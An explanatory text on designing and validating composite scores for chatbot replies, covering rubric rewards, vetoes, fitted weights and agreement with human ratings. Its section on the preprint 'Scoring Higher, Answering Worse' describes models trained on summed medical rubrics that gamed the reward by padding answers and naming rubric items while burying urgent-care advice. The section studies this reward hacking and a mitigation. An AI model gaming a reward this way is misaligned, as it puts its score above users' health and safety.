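The main results use α = 0.10. In a ten-turn conversation, this gives every turn a weight of 0.10, which is a plain average. If the conversation ends after five turns, the first two still have a weight of 0.10 each and the other three have 0.27 each, so the early turns count for less than in a plain average, although the weighting is meant to make them count for more.

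Raising α from 0.05 to 0.15, which gives early turns more weight, had little effect on the ranking because 16 of the 17 chatbots showed less empathy in the first two turns than later, so their scores fell together. There are a few small swaps in the figures from Gong and colleagues, although they report that no chatbots changed places. With one set of users, Google's Gemma-4-31B led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 75.4 to 75.2 when early turns counted least and trailed it by 73.0 to 73.2 when they counted most. Such gaps are too small to mean much with 100 conversations per chatbot.

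Scoring the whole conversation can capture something that no weighting of turn scores does. Gong and colleagues also asked the judge whether the chatbot had helped the user reach their goal by the end. With one set of simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly identified the user's underlying intention in 48% of turns, and users reached their goal in 53% of its conversations. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite identified the intention in 8% of turns, but users reached their goal in 89% of its conversations. The judge and the simulated users ran on the same Gemini model, so these percentages may not carry over to real users.

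### Summed and grouped rubrics in medical training

Compensation is most harmful in training, where a chatbot can learn to rely on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a preprint from September 2026, measures this harm. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. A judge model marked each criterion yes or no, and the reward was the usual weighted sum of these marks divided by the highest possible sum.

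The researchers then tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using two measures. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Under the summed reward, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

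The model's answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the summed reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no bigger than a harmless paraphrase caused.

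Their alternative, called ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine these follow the steps of a consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

R = Σₖ Wₖgₖ / Σₖ Wₖ, where gₖ = Πᵢ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, gₖ is the product of the q values in group k, and Wₖ is the total weight of the group's criteria. For a criterion that describes a fault, q is 1 when the fault is absent. A language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the reply contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

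Grouping changes how much the model gains by meeting a single criterion. Suppose three equal criteria carry 40% of the total weight. Each is worth 0.4/3, or about 0.13, when they are summed, but when they are grouped, each is worth 0.4 times the probability that the reply meets the other two. If the criteria are independent and the other two have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the third is worth 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.95, it is worth 0.36. The model therefore gains little from meeting one easy criterion unless it is also likely to meet the others.

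The table gives the main results for the smaller model. Each trained version is an average of three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
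| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the way they were combined clearly mattered. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria recovered almost nothing. Partial credit worked about as well as strict all-or-nothing groups, and so did asking the judge to read the whole list and give one mark from 1 to 10. The researchers don't claim that a strict rule is better. In all the successful versions, no single criterion earns points by itself.

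The choice of criteria made a similar difference. When the researchers added one criterion to the summed rubric, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. With the same criterion added to ProRubric, appropriateness was 43.1. They do not count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physician criteria.

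Training with ProRubric still left the model's appropriateness score well below its original 54.1. ProRubric adds up the groups' points, so extra material can still raise the reward, and the answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. A moderate penalty for drifting from the original model helped, giving ProRubric 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness, compared with 27.7 and 27.9 for the summed reward under the same penalty. Training the model to copy good example answers gave a higher appropriateness score, 66.3, and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered the model's scores on medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions.

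The pattern was weaker in other fields. These comparisons used four general criteria, such as whether a reply deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows how much each reward changed the average score from the untrained model's.

| Field | Summed reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
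| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The summed reward did limited harm in dialogue, the field closest to a shop's chatbot, and most of that harm came from unnecessary material in the replies. Two judge models that compared whole replies without a rubric even chose the trained model over the untrained one in 76% and 55% of the pairs where they picked a winner. In medicine, they chose the untrained model in 66% and 94% of such pairs. Writing improved under both rewards, and the researchers leave the reason open.

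All of these verdicts come from language models. The main judge's agreement with physicians' marks was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, nearly matching the average physician's 0.65. On complex answers, its agreement fell to 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians. The loss under the summed reward was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8, when measured by a judge from the same family as the one used in training. The two judges that compared whole replies disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the medical answers. One chose the untrained model's reply in 33% of decided pairs and the other in 80%. The tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cover only single replies, whereas a real consultation usually involves questions back and forth.

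### Vetoes and detector errors

A veto drops a reply to the bottom of the ranking whether the flagged breach is real or a false alarm. The original formula subtracts at most 0.3 points for a false alarm, so an otherwise excellent reply might still rank first.

False alarms also add up quickly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, and one flag is enough to veto a conversation. If its errors are independent, it rejects 40% of faultless ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Twenty rules with a false alarm rate of 1% each would reject 18% of faultless single replies. Groups have the same weakness if a judge checks their criteria one by one. A judge that correctly recognises a met criterion 95% of the time would pass a perfect reply on a group of six only 74% of the time. In practice, errors often occur together on the same difficult replies, so the actual rejection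 rates are somewhat lower.

A softer veto, like the one DeepMind used to choose among Sparrow's replies, multiplies the rest of the score by the probability that the reply is acceptable:

S = (0.6x + 0.1t)(1 − p)

The copied but wrong reply B then scores 0.688 × 0.10 = 0.069. The correct reply A scores 0.412 and would stay ahead of B even if the judge mistakenly gave it a penalty as high as 0.83. Under the hard veto, A would lose its lead once its penalty passed 0.5. Small probabilities across many rules are still a problem. A harmless reply with a probability of 0.05 on each of twenty rules keeps only 36% of its score if the designer multiplies by all twenty factors.

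For the shop, a hard veto makes sense where a breach is serious and easy to detect, as when a pattern match finds a customer's full card number in a reply. The softer version is better for the returns policy rule, because the judge will sometimes misread a correct answer. The shop also needs a fallback for when every candidate reply fails, and the safest option is probably to pass the customer to a member of staff.

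## Choosing the weights from human ratings

A veto can deal with the worst replies, such as one that reveals a customer's card number. The shop still has to decide how much weight to give similarity, politeness and smaller faults when scoring the rest. The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the headphones example are invented. A real shop could set its weights by judgement or fit them to human ratings, using anything from a plain average to a neural network.

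### Weights set by hand

A designer can set weights without any ratings by deciding how much of one component should make up for another. Suppose the shop's staff agree that full politeness is worth 0.1 of similarity and that a certain breach of a rule should cancel 0.8 of similarity. The score is then

S = similarity − 0.8 · penalty + 0.1 · style

The wrong reply that copies the reference almost word for word now scores 0.980 − 0.720 + 0.100 = 0.360, and the correct, blunt reply scores 0.700 − 0.016 = 0.684. With the original weights, the wrong reply scored higher, 0.418 to 0.414, because a rule breach cancelled only 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 of similarity.

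Staff can discuss such exchange rates without knowing statistics, but they won't know whether customers would agree. In OpenAI's work on Rule-Based Rewards, hand-set weights generally did worse than fitted ones.

A language model can also propose the weights. In a method called DnA-Eval, the model names three things that matter for a particular request, gives each a weight and scores the reply on each. Sympathy could then count for more in a reply to a complaint than in a reply to a question about opening hours. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with asking the same model for a single rating, using the instructions given to the human raters. It measured agreement with people's helpfulness ratings of chatbot replies by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of reply pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in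 opposite orders. A value of 0.3 therefore means that, leaving ties aside, they agree on 65% of pairs.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DnA-Eval reached 0.255 and the single rating 0.259. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, they reached 0.260 and 0.334. Splitting the judgement into parts and weighting them sensibly did not help with either model, and it made the result clearly worse with Qwen3-32B.

### Equal weights

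Giving every component the same weight is simpler still. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by default for animated characters that talk to each other on video. Before a character speaks, GPT-4o writes several candidate replies and scores each from 0 to 10 for empathy, for how well it serves the character's private goal, and for consistency with the character's personality and the conversation so far. The system averages the three scores and uses the reply with the highest average. For example, a reply with scores of 9, 3 and 6 averages 6.0, so it loses to one with scores of 6, 6 and 7, which averages 6.3.

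In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that putting all the components on one scale and adding them up often predicts about as well as using fitted weights, provided the designer knows whether each component should raise or lower the total. With little data, simple addition can even predict better, because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample.

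Little is lost because totals computed with different weights can still be highly correlated. If two components have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, a total that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with one that gives the first component twice the weight of the second. The two totals therefore rank replies almost identically. Even if the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between the totals is 0.95.

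Equal weights do badly when some components are much better than others. If one component has a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, and the designer adds nine that are uncorrelated with the ratings and with one another, the equally weighted total has a correlation of only 0.6/√10, or about 0.19. Amazon's unified score for its socialbots may have had a milder form of this problem.

### Linear regression and PARADISE

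Linear regression finds the weights that best predict a set of human ratings. The usual method, least squares, chooses a constant w₀ and weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ)²

Here yⱼ is people's rating of reply j and xᵢⱼ is the value of component i for that reply. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. Squaring it makes one error of 2 points count as much as four errors of 1 point. If people dislike replies with a high penalty, the penalty's weight comes out negative, so the designer doesn't have to specify a minus sign.

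Walker and colleagues used regression in this way to score spoken dialogue systems in PARADISE:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Task success, κ, measures how well the details the system recorded, such as a departure city, match what the caller wanted, after adjusting for chance matches. The costs, cᵢ, include the length of the dialogue and the number of misunderstandings the caller had to correct. N converts each measure to a z-score so that the weights are comparable. Callers rate their satisfaction in a questionnaire, and a regression of their answers on κ and the costs gives the weights α and wᵢ.

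Suppose the weight on task success, α, is 0.5 and the weight on dialogue length is 0.3. A call with task success one standard deviation above average and length two standard deviations above average scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, because the penalty for length is larger than the credit for success. Once developers have the weights, they can score further calls without a questionnaire, as long as callers' priorities stay the same.

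### A hybrid metric for open conversation

For small talk, Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced task success with signs that a conversation is going well, and called the result a hybrid metric. Some of its components are the emoji-based measures of tone and emotional match, and the credit for questions, that also appear in style scores. The others are:

- the change in the user's tone from before a reply to after it
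- the slope between the lowest and highest points of the user's tone over the conversation
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user writes "ha"
- the number of words the user writes
- the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the user's message and the reply
- three similarities based on word vectors: the embedding average, vector extrema and greedy matching

Several of these describe the user's messages rather than the chatbot's, on the theory that people who enjoy a conversation write more and laugh more.

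The researchers built twelve chatbots by training each of three model designs on either film dialogue or Reddit conversations, with or without an extra step that taught the model about emotion and meaning. People chatted with a bot for at least three turns (5.4 on average), then rated it on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Each bot received between 36 and 56 ratings, for a total of 565. The researchers then used linear regression to fit the weights to the quality ratings.

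To test the metric on a bot, Ghandeharioun and colleagues first fitted the weights without that bot's conversations, so that the regression could not pick up the bot's quirks. They then had the bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns, feeding each of its messages back to it as the next input. The program calculated the components for these conversations, applied the weights and averaged the results, so scoring a new chatbot this way requires no human users.

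Across the bots, the metric's correlation with human ratings was above 0.7 for quality and above 0.8 for empathy. The researchers report correlations below 0.5 for earlier automatic measures.

The published averages make this gap look less certain. People preferred the bots trained on Reddit, whose average quality ratings ran from 2.53 to 2.86, to the bots trained on films, whose averages ran from 2.02 to 2.55. Scoring every Reddit bot 1 and every film bot 0 would give a correlation of about 0.83 with these averages. The embedding average, one of the earlier measures, has a correlation of about 0.87 with them when calculated from the paper's tables, so the figures below 0.5 presumably come from a different calculation, perhaps over individual ratings. All of these correlations are imprecise because there are only twelve bots.

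Self-play also changes what the components mean. The regression estimated how well a human user's laughter predicts quality, but in self-play the same bot also plays the user. Constant questions and very high similarity between consecutive messages were associated with less varied replies in self-play, although both had been useful signs of quality in conversations with people.

### Why single weights are hard to interpret

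The hybrid metric's weights changed little when the researchers left out one bot at a time. They still advise against interpreting individual weights, because some components overlap, such as the three word-vector similarities. The small changes are also only limited evidence that the weights are stable, because any two of the fits share ten of their eleven bots and should give similar results.

An invented example with two components shows the problem. If both components and the ratings are z-scores, least squares gives the first component the weight

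w₁ = (r₁ − r · r₂) / (1 − r²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the components' correlations with the ratings and r is their correlation with each other. The formula for w₂ swaps r₁ and r₂. Suppose two similarity measures have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In one sample of ratings, their correlations with the ratings are 0.40 and 0.38. The first measure then gets a weight of 0.40 and the second a weight of 0. In another sample, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.36, and the weights become 0.80 and −0.40. A designer who saw only the second result might conclude that people dislike whatever the second measure captures.

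Chance alone can produce such a change. With 80 ratings, the difference between these two correlations has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be 0.02 in one sample and 0.06 in the next. Halving the standard error would take four times as many ratings.

The prediction is much more stable than the weights. Because the two measures nearly always rise and fall together, a weight of 0.40 on the first alone gives almost the same total as weights of 0.80 on the first and −0.40 on the second. The choice between these weights matters for replies on which the measures disagree, and such replies become common if someone changes the chatbot to raise the score.

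Regularisation makes the weights steadier by penalising large ones. Ridge regression, a common form, minimises

(1/m) Σⱼ (error on reply j)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where m is the number of ratings and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two components carry nearly the same information, the cheapest way to use it is to divide the weight between them, since 0.2² + 0.2² is less than 0.4² + 0². The table shows the effect on the example.

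| Correlations with ratings | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.40 and 0.00 | 0.18 and 0.14 |
| 0.42 and 0.36 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0.21 and 0.10 |

The ridge weights barely change, and neither is negative, but the predicted ratings are too close to the average. This matters little for ranking replies, but it matters if the shop wants to know whether a reply would get a 3 or a 4. The usual way to choose λ is to try several values, fitting the weights to part of the ratings each time, and keep the value that best predicts the rest.

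### Weights scaled by correlation

Another way to avoid implausible weights is to calculate each one separately. *MME-CRS* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) won the competition for automatic dialogue measures in which the baseline's correlation averaged 0.18. It calculates seven scores: one each for fluency, relevance to the conversation, topic coherence and engagement, and three for how specific the reply is.

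For each quality that people had rated, such as relevance or grammar, they calculated the correlation between each score and the human ratings on 300 sampled dialogues per dataset. They set negative correlations to 0 and turned the rest into weights:

wₖ = rₖᵈ / Σᵢ rᵢᵈ

A larger power d shifts weight towards the scores that correlate most strongly with the human ratings. Suppose that three scores have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with the ratings. With d = 2, the squared correlations are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.26, so the first weight is 0.16/0.26 ≈ 0.62.

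| Power | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 (equal weights) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| d = 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| d = 2 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| d = 3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The last step averages the weights for each quality over those of the 14 development datasets that include it. This also acts as a kind of regularisation, because chance patterns in one dataset partly cancel those in another.

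On the competition's unseen test data, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.310 with d = 2 and 0.276 with equal weights. Powers of 1 and 3 gave 0.300 and 0.298. Choosing a separate power for each quality in each dataset gave only 0.296, probably because the finer tuning fitted peculiarities of the development data. The runner-up reached 0.299, so the winners' lead over the other teams was smaller than their gain over equal weights, and with d = 1 they would have been practically level with the runner-up.

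Calculating each weight separately ignores overlap between scores. If the designer adds an exact copy of the first score in the example, the two copies together receive 0.32/0.42 = 0.76 of the weight instead of 0.62, although the copy adds no information. The competition entry had two overlapping scores, relevance and topic coherence. Removing the first lowered the average correlation to 0.295 and removing the second lowered it to 0.278, but removing both lowered it to 0.111. Each could largely replace the other, and most of the correlation depended on having at least one of them.

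### AutoMetrics and partial least squares

Ryan and colleagues automate the choice of components as well as the weights. Their program starts from a description of the task and a small set of human ratings. A language model writes 17 new measures, and in most of them an LLM judge checks a single criterion or applies a rubric. The program adds them to a bank of 48 published measures, picks the 30 that seem most relevant to the task, and calculates them for every rated reply.

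With 30 measures and perhaps 80 ratings, ordinary least squares would be very unstable, and with fewer ratings than measures it would have no unique solution. AutoMetrics therefore uses partial least squares. It converts every measure to z-scores and looks for the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

Here X holds the measures, y holds the ratings and Xw is the weighted total for each reply. In the best w, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. For measures with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are in the ratio 4:3:1, the same as in the competition entry with d = 1. A second step multiplies the total by a constant to put it on the scale of the ratings.

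In the example with two nearly identical similarity measures, partial least squares gives final weights of 0.21 and 0.20 in the first sample and 0.22 and 0.19 in the second. These weights are even steadier than those from ridge regression, but the method shares the weakness of counting overlapping measures more than once.

The program then keeps the five measures with the largest weights and refits them. If a measure written by the language model gets a negative weight, the program drops it, because the model designed all its measures to rise with quality. Published measures may keep a negative weight, since some, such as length, can rightly lower a conciseness score.

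The table shows Kendall correlations with people's helpfulness ratings of chatbot replies, the task in the study closest to scoring a shop's chatbot.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best single published measure | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| One rating from the judge | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.324 | 0.342 |

With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics did much better than a single rating from the judge but slightly worse than the best published measure. With Qwen3-32B it came first, but by less than the uncertainty in the figures. The bank already held measures made for replies of this kind, which left little to gain. In tests on development data, the top measure alone scored 0.393, five measures together scored 0.387, and twenty scored 0.350.

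The benefit was larger on a task that had no existing measure. On thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of product descriptions, AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B reached 0.382, compared with 0.272 for a single rating from the judge and 0.193 for the best published measure.

Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of ratings from 5 to as many as 640 on three tasks, including chatbot helpfulness. Agreement with people stopped improving at about 80 ratings. With fewer, results varied a lot from run to run. Leaving out the published measures then worked better on unfamiliar tasks, because with so few ratings some of them match people's opinions by chance. Small samples can also give poor results. For example, on the study's travel-planning task, which had 37 replies for fitting, AutoMetrics' agreement with people was 0.365 using one judge model and −0.034 using the other.

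Eighty ratings are enough for this method because it estimates each weight from one correlation and keeps only five measures. Some other methods need more, and the ratings help only if the rated conversations resemble the ones the shop wants to score.

### Non-linear combinations

All the methods so far add up weighted components. *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) compares a weighted sum with a more flexible combination.

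For the weighted sum, Bayesian optimisation searches directly for the weights that give the highest rank correlation with human ratings. It tries a few sets of weights, estimates from the results how the correlation depends on the weights, and next tries a set that looks promising or is in a little-explored range. When two measures are almost the same, as with two versions of the word-overlap measure ROUGE, the search often gives one of them a weight of zero, so a zero weight doesn't mean that a measure is useless.

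The flexible version uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the components, such as whether similarity is above 0.7, and gives a number at the end of each path. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model can represent rules such as "politeness counts only if the answer is correct", which a weighted sum of the components cannot.

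| Combination | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.151 | 0.824 | 0.449 |
| Fitted weighted sum | 0.174 | 0.819 | 0.512 |
| Decision trees | 0.210 | 0.825 | 0.536 |

The first and last columns give Kendall correlations with human ratings, while the translation figures average several kinds of agreement. Fitting made no real difference for translation, where many of the measures already work well. It helped most with question answering, where the measures varied greatly in quality. A combination of reward models chose the better of two chatbot replies 92.5% of the time with equal weights, 93.5% with a fitted sum and 92.9% with trees.

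Better components helped far more than better weights. On summaries, the best combination of older measures reached 0.210, while G-Eval, a GPT-4 judge, reached 0.422 on its own. The best combination that included such judges reached 0.447.

Trees also need more data, because fitting them involves many more choices that can be wrong. Ryan and colleagues applied XGBoost to the measures that Winata and colleagues had used, and obtained 0.204 on chatbot helpfulness, well below the best single measure. On product descriptions, with 57 examples for fitting, the result was −0.214, so the score tended to rank worse descriptions above better ones.

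### Raters who want different things

Using a single set of weights assumes that everyone values the same qualities in a reply. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, checked this by having dialogue researchers rate 360 replies. The raters judged whether each reply was understandable, natural, interesting, in keeping with the conversation and based on a supplied fact, then gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each of five raters, predicting the rater's overall marks from their ratings of the five qualities. One rater gave most weight to naturalness, while another cared more about the use of the supplied fact.

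To make these weights easier to read in their chart, Mehri and Eskenazi put them through a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1, so a quality that counted against a reply would still appear with a small positive weight.

If half of a shop's raters put 80% of the weight on accuracy and 20% on warmth, and the other half do the opposite, a regression on all their ratings gives about 50% to each. These weights match no rater's, and they change with the mix of people who take part. If lenient raters see more of the polite replies, their leniency also inflates the weight on politeness. Subtracting each rater's average first removes most of this bias, if everyone has rated enough replies. Ghandeharioun and colleagues rescaled ratings this way to check their comparison of bots, but only 301 of their 565 ratings came from people who had given at least ten.

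*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate combination for every rater without training each one from scratch. An LLM judge reads a conversation and answers nine questions about it, eight about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and one about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. A small neural network then uses the probability the judge gives to each possible answer to predict how a particular person would answer.

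At every layer, the network's weights for rater a are the sum W + Wᵃ. W is learned from everyone's ratings, and Wᵃ adjusts it for rater a. The network can therefore rely mostly on W for someone who has given only thirty ratings. It predicts a probability for each possible rating and uses these probabilities to calculate a weighted average. For example, if the probabilities of ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted rating is 2.8.

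Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings by 24 professional annotators, who judged 250 artificial conversations about Microsoft's cloud software. They trained it first on all nine questions and then on satisfaction alone. To limit overfitting, they used early stopping, another form of regularisation. They tested the network on 223 conversations that 13 of the annotators had held themselves.

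| Method | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Judge's own satisfaction rating | 0.143 |
| Network using only that rating | 0.211 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.350 |
| The same without adjustments for each rater | 0.198 |
| Network given the annotators' own answers to the other eight questions | 0.717 |

Adjusting for the rater mattered as much as asking more questions. But the fit seems fragile. Removing the question about whether the chatbot cited its sources lowered the correlation to 0.075, which is less than with the satisfaction question alone. A robust combination of eight questions should do at least as well as one of them.

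The last row shows that most of the error comes from the judge, an older model called GPT-3.5, because the network predicts satisfaction fairly well when its components are people's own answers. *USR* reports a similar gap. Its automatic measures reached a correlation of 0.42 with overall marks on the same kind of replies, while a regression on people's own ratings of the five qualities reached 0.97. The 0.97 is inflated because the instructions told raters to base the overall mark on the answers they had just given.

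A shop doesn't know which rater a new customer resembles, so it can average the predictions for all its raters. If the raters fall into two clear groups, such as people who want a quick answer and people who want reassurance, it can instead keep a set of weights for each group.

### Rare faults and uninformed raters

Ratings of ordinary replies are little help in setting the penalty for rare faults. If 0.2% of replies break a rule, a random sample of 200 will probably contain no breach, and a regression can't estimate a weight for a component that is always 0. Even at 2%, the penalty's weight would depend on about four replies. The shop can write some bad replies and have people rate those too, as OpenAI's researchers generated faulty replies to fit their weights. Otherwise it has to set this weight by hand.

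Fitted weights also reproduce the raters' oversights. In the headphones example, someone who doesn't know the returns policy would probably prefer the warm, wrong reply to the blunt, correct one. A regression on such ratings would raise the weight on politeness and could give no weight to the penalty for misstating the policy. The shop should therefore show its raters the policy first, or use staff who already know it.

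## Testing whether the score agrees with people

A score fitted to a set of ratings will agree with those ratings to some extent, even if its weights mostly reflect chance. To find out whether the score works, the shop has to compare it with new ratings.

### Four measures of agreement

For scores x and human ratings y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² · Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²)

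Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's correlation and pairwise accuracy both come from comparing replies two at a time. If the score and the raters put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

Kendall = (C − D) / (C + D)  accuracy = C / (C + D)

Suppose staff who know the returns policy rate the headphones replies A, B and C as 4, 2 and 1. The original composite scores were 0.414, 0.595 and 0.260. Both rankings put the insulting reply C last, but the staff put A first and the score puts B first.

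| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.28 |
| Spearman | 0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.67 |

All four values describe the same three replies, so a Spearman correlation of 0.50 in one study is not necessarily better than a Kendall correlation of 0.33 in another. An accuracy of 0.67 sounds better than it is, since guessing would give 0.5.

### Whole systems and single replies

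A score can rank chatbots well and still be poor at judging single replies. Suppose each human rating is the sum of the chatbot's general quality, with a variance of 0.09, and a part specific to the reply, with a variance of 1. The score has the same two parts. It captures general quality perfectly, but its reply-specific part has a correlation of only 0.2 with people's. Across single replies from many chatbots, the correlation is

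(0.09 + 0.2) / (0.09 + 1) = 0.27

Averaging 100 replies per chatbot divides the reply-specific terms by 100, and the correlation between the averages is

(0.09 + 0.002) / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.92

A consistent bias, such as one towards courteous replies, survives the averaging.

The test should therefore match how the shop will use the score. To compare chatbots, the shop needs to know how well their average scores agree with their average human ratings, while choosing among candidate replies calls for pairwise accuracy on replies to the same message. Correlation across replies to many different messages can mislead when the shop is choosing replies, because a score may do well by giving high marks to replies to easy messages.

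### How uncertain a correlation is

Correlations between systems usually rest on few data points. The hybrid metric's correlation of more than 0.7 with quality ratings, for example, came from twelve chatbots. To find the uncertainty, statisticians first transform the correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n systems, the 95% interval for z, the Fisher transformation of the correlation r, is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 and n = 12, z is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96/3 = 0.653, giving an interval of 0.214 to 1.521. Reversing the transformation gives correlations from about 0.21 to 0.91, so the score's agreement with people could be very weak or very strong. Even with 100 systems, the interval for the same r would be 0.58 to 0.79.

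The formula also assumes that the systems are independent, but the twelve chatbots were variants of three model designs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Automatic measures are also hard to tell apart when they are tested on few systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared 35 measures of translation quality on 17 translation systems. The measures' Kendall correlations with human rankings of the systems took only 13 different values, so many measures tied.

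### The limit set by disagreement among raters

No score can predict the random part of a rating. If two raters' ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the highest correlation that any score can expect with that average is √R. With ρ = 0.4, this limit is 0.63 for one rater, 0.82 for three and 0.93 for ten.

A score can agree with the average rating better than raters agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues describe a dataset in which eight to ten people rated each reply. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.45, while the best automatic measure had a correlation of 0.60 with their average rating. An average of eight or more ratings is easier to predict than a single rating, so the higher figure does not mean that the measure is better than a person at rating replies.

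Agreement between raters varies by dataset and question. On the datasets that Zhang and colleagues list, it ranges from 0.30 for whether a reply is understandable to 0.84 for whether a reply is relevant. Even careful raters can have low agreement when nearly every reply is understandable, because there is little real difference for them to agree on.

### Holding out systems and domains

Testing on randomly held-out replies can miss errors that appear only with a new chatbot. Suppose the shop's ratings cover a careful, long-winded chatbot with an average of 4 and a hasty, brief one with an average of 2. A regression will give length a high weight and predict the ratings of held-out replies from these two chatbots well. A third chatbot that rambles would then get high scores for bad answers. The shop can only discover this by holding out all of one chatbot's replies, as in the test of the hybrid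 metric. It also needs to hold out whole subjects, since a score fitted to questions about returns may fail on questions about delivery.

In the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), which Zhang and colleagues describe, nine teams could tune their measures on 14 public datasets, and the organisers then tested those measures on five hidden ones. The rules forbade training a model directly on human quality ratings, because such models overfit easily. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the ratings.

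| Entry | Development datasets | Hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Team 5 (winner) | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Team 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Team 7 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Team 7 had the best results on 11 of the 14 development datasets, but its measure performed very poorly on the hidden ones. All nine teams did worse on the hidden data, which the organisers attribute to differences between the two collections. However, the organisers' baseline did better on the hidden data than on the development data, so the hidden data cannot simply have been harder. The teams had probably fitted their measures too closely to the development data.

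The organisers' figures for the top two teams are slightly lower than those in the winners' paper, perhaps because the two papers average differently. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The winner reached 0.40 on one hidden dataset but only 0.12 on another, which contained only replies written by people. Such replies probably vary less in quality, so there is less difference for a measure to detect.

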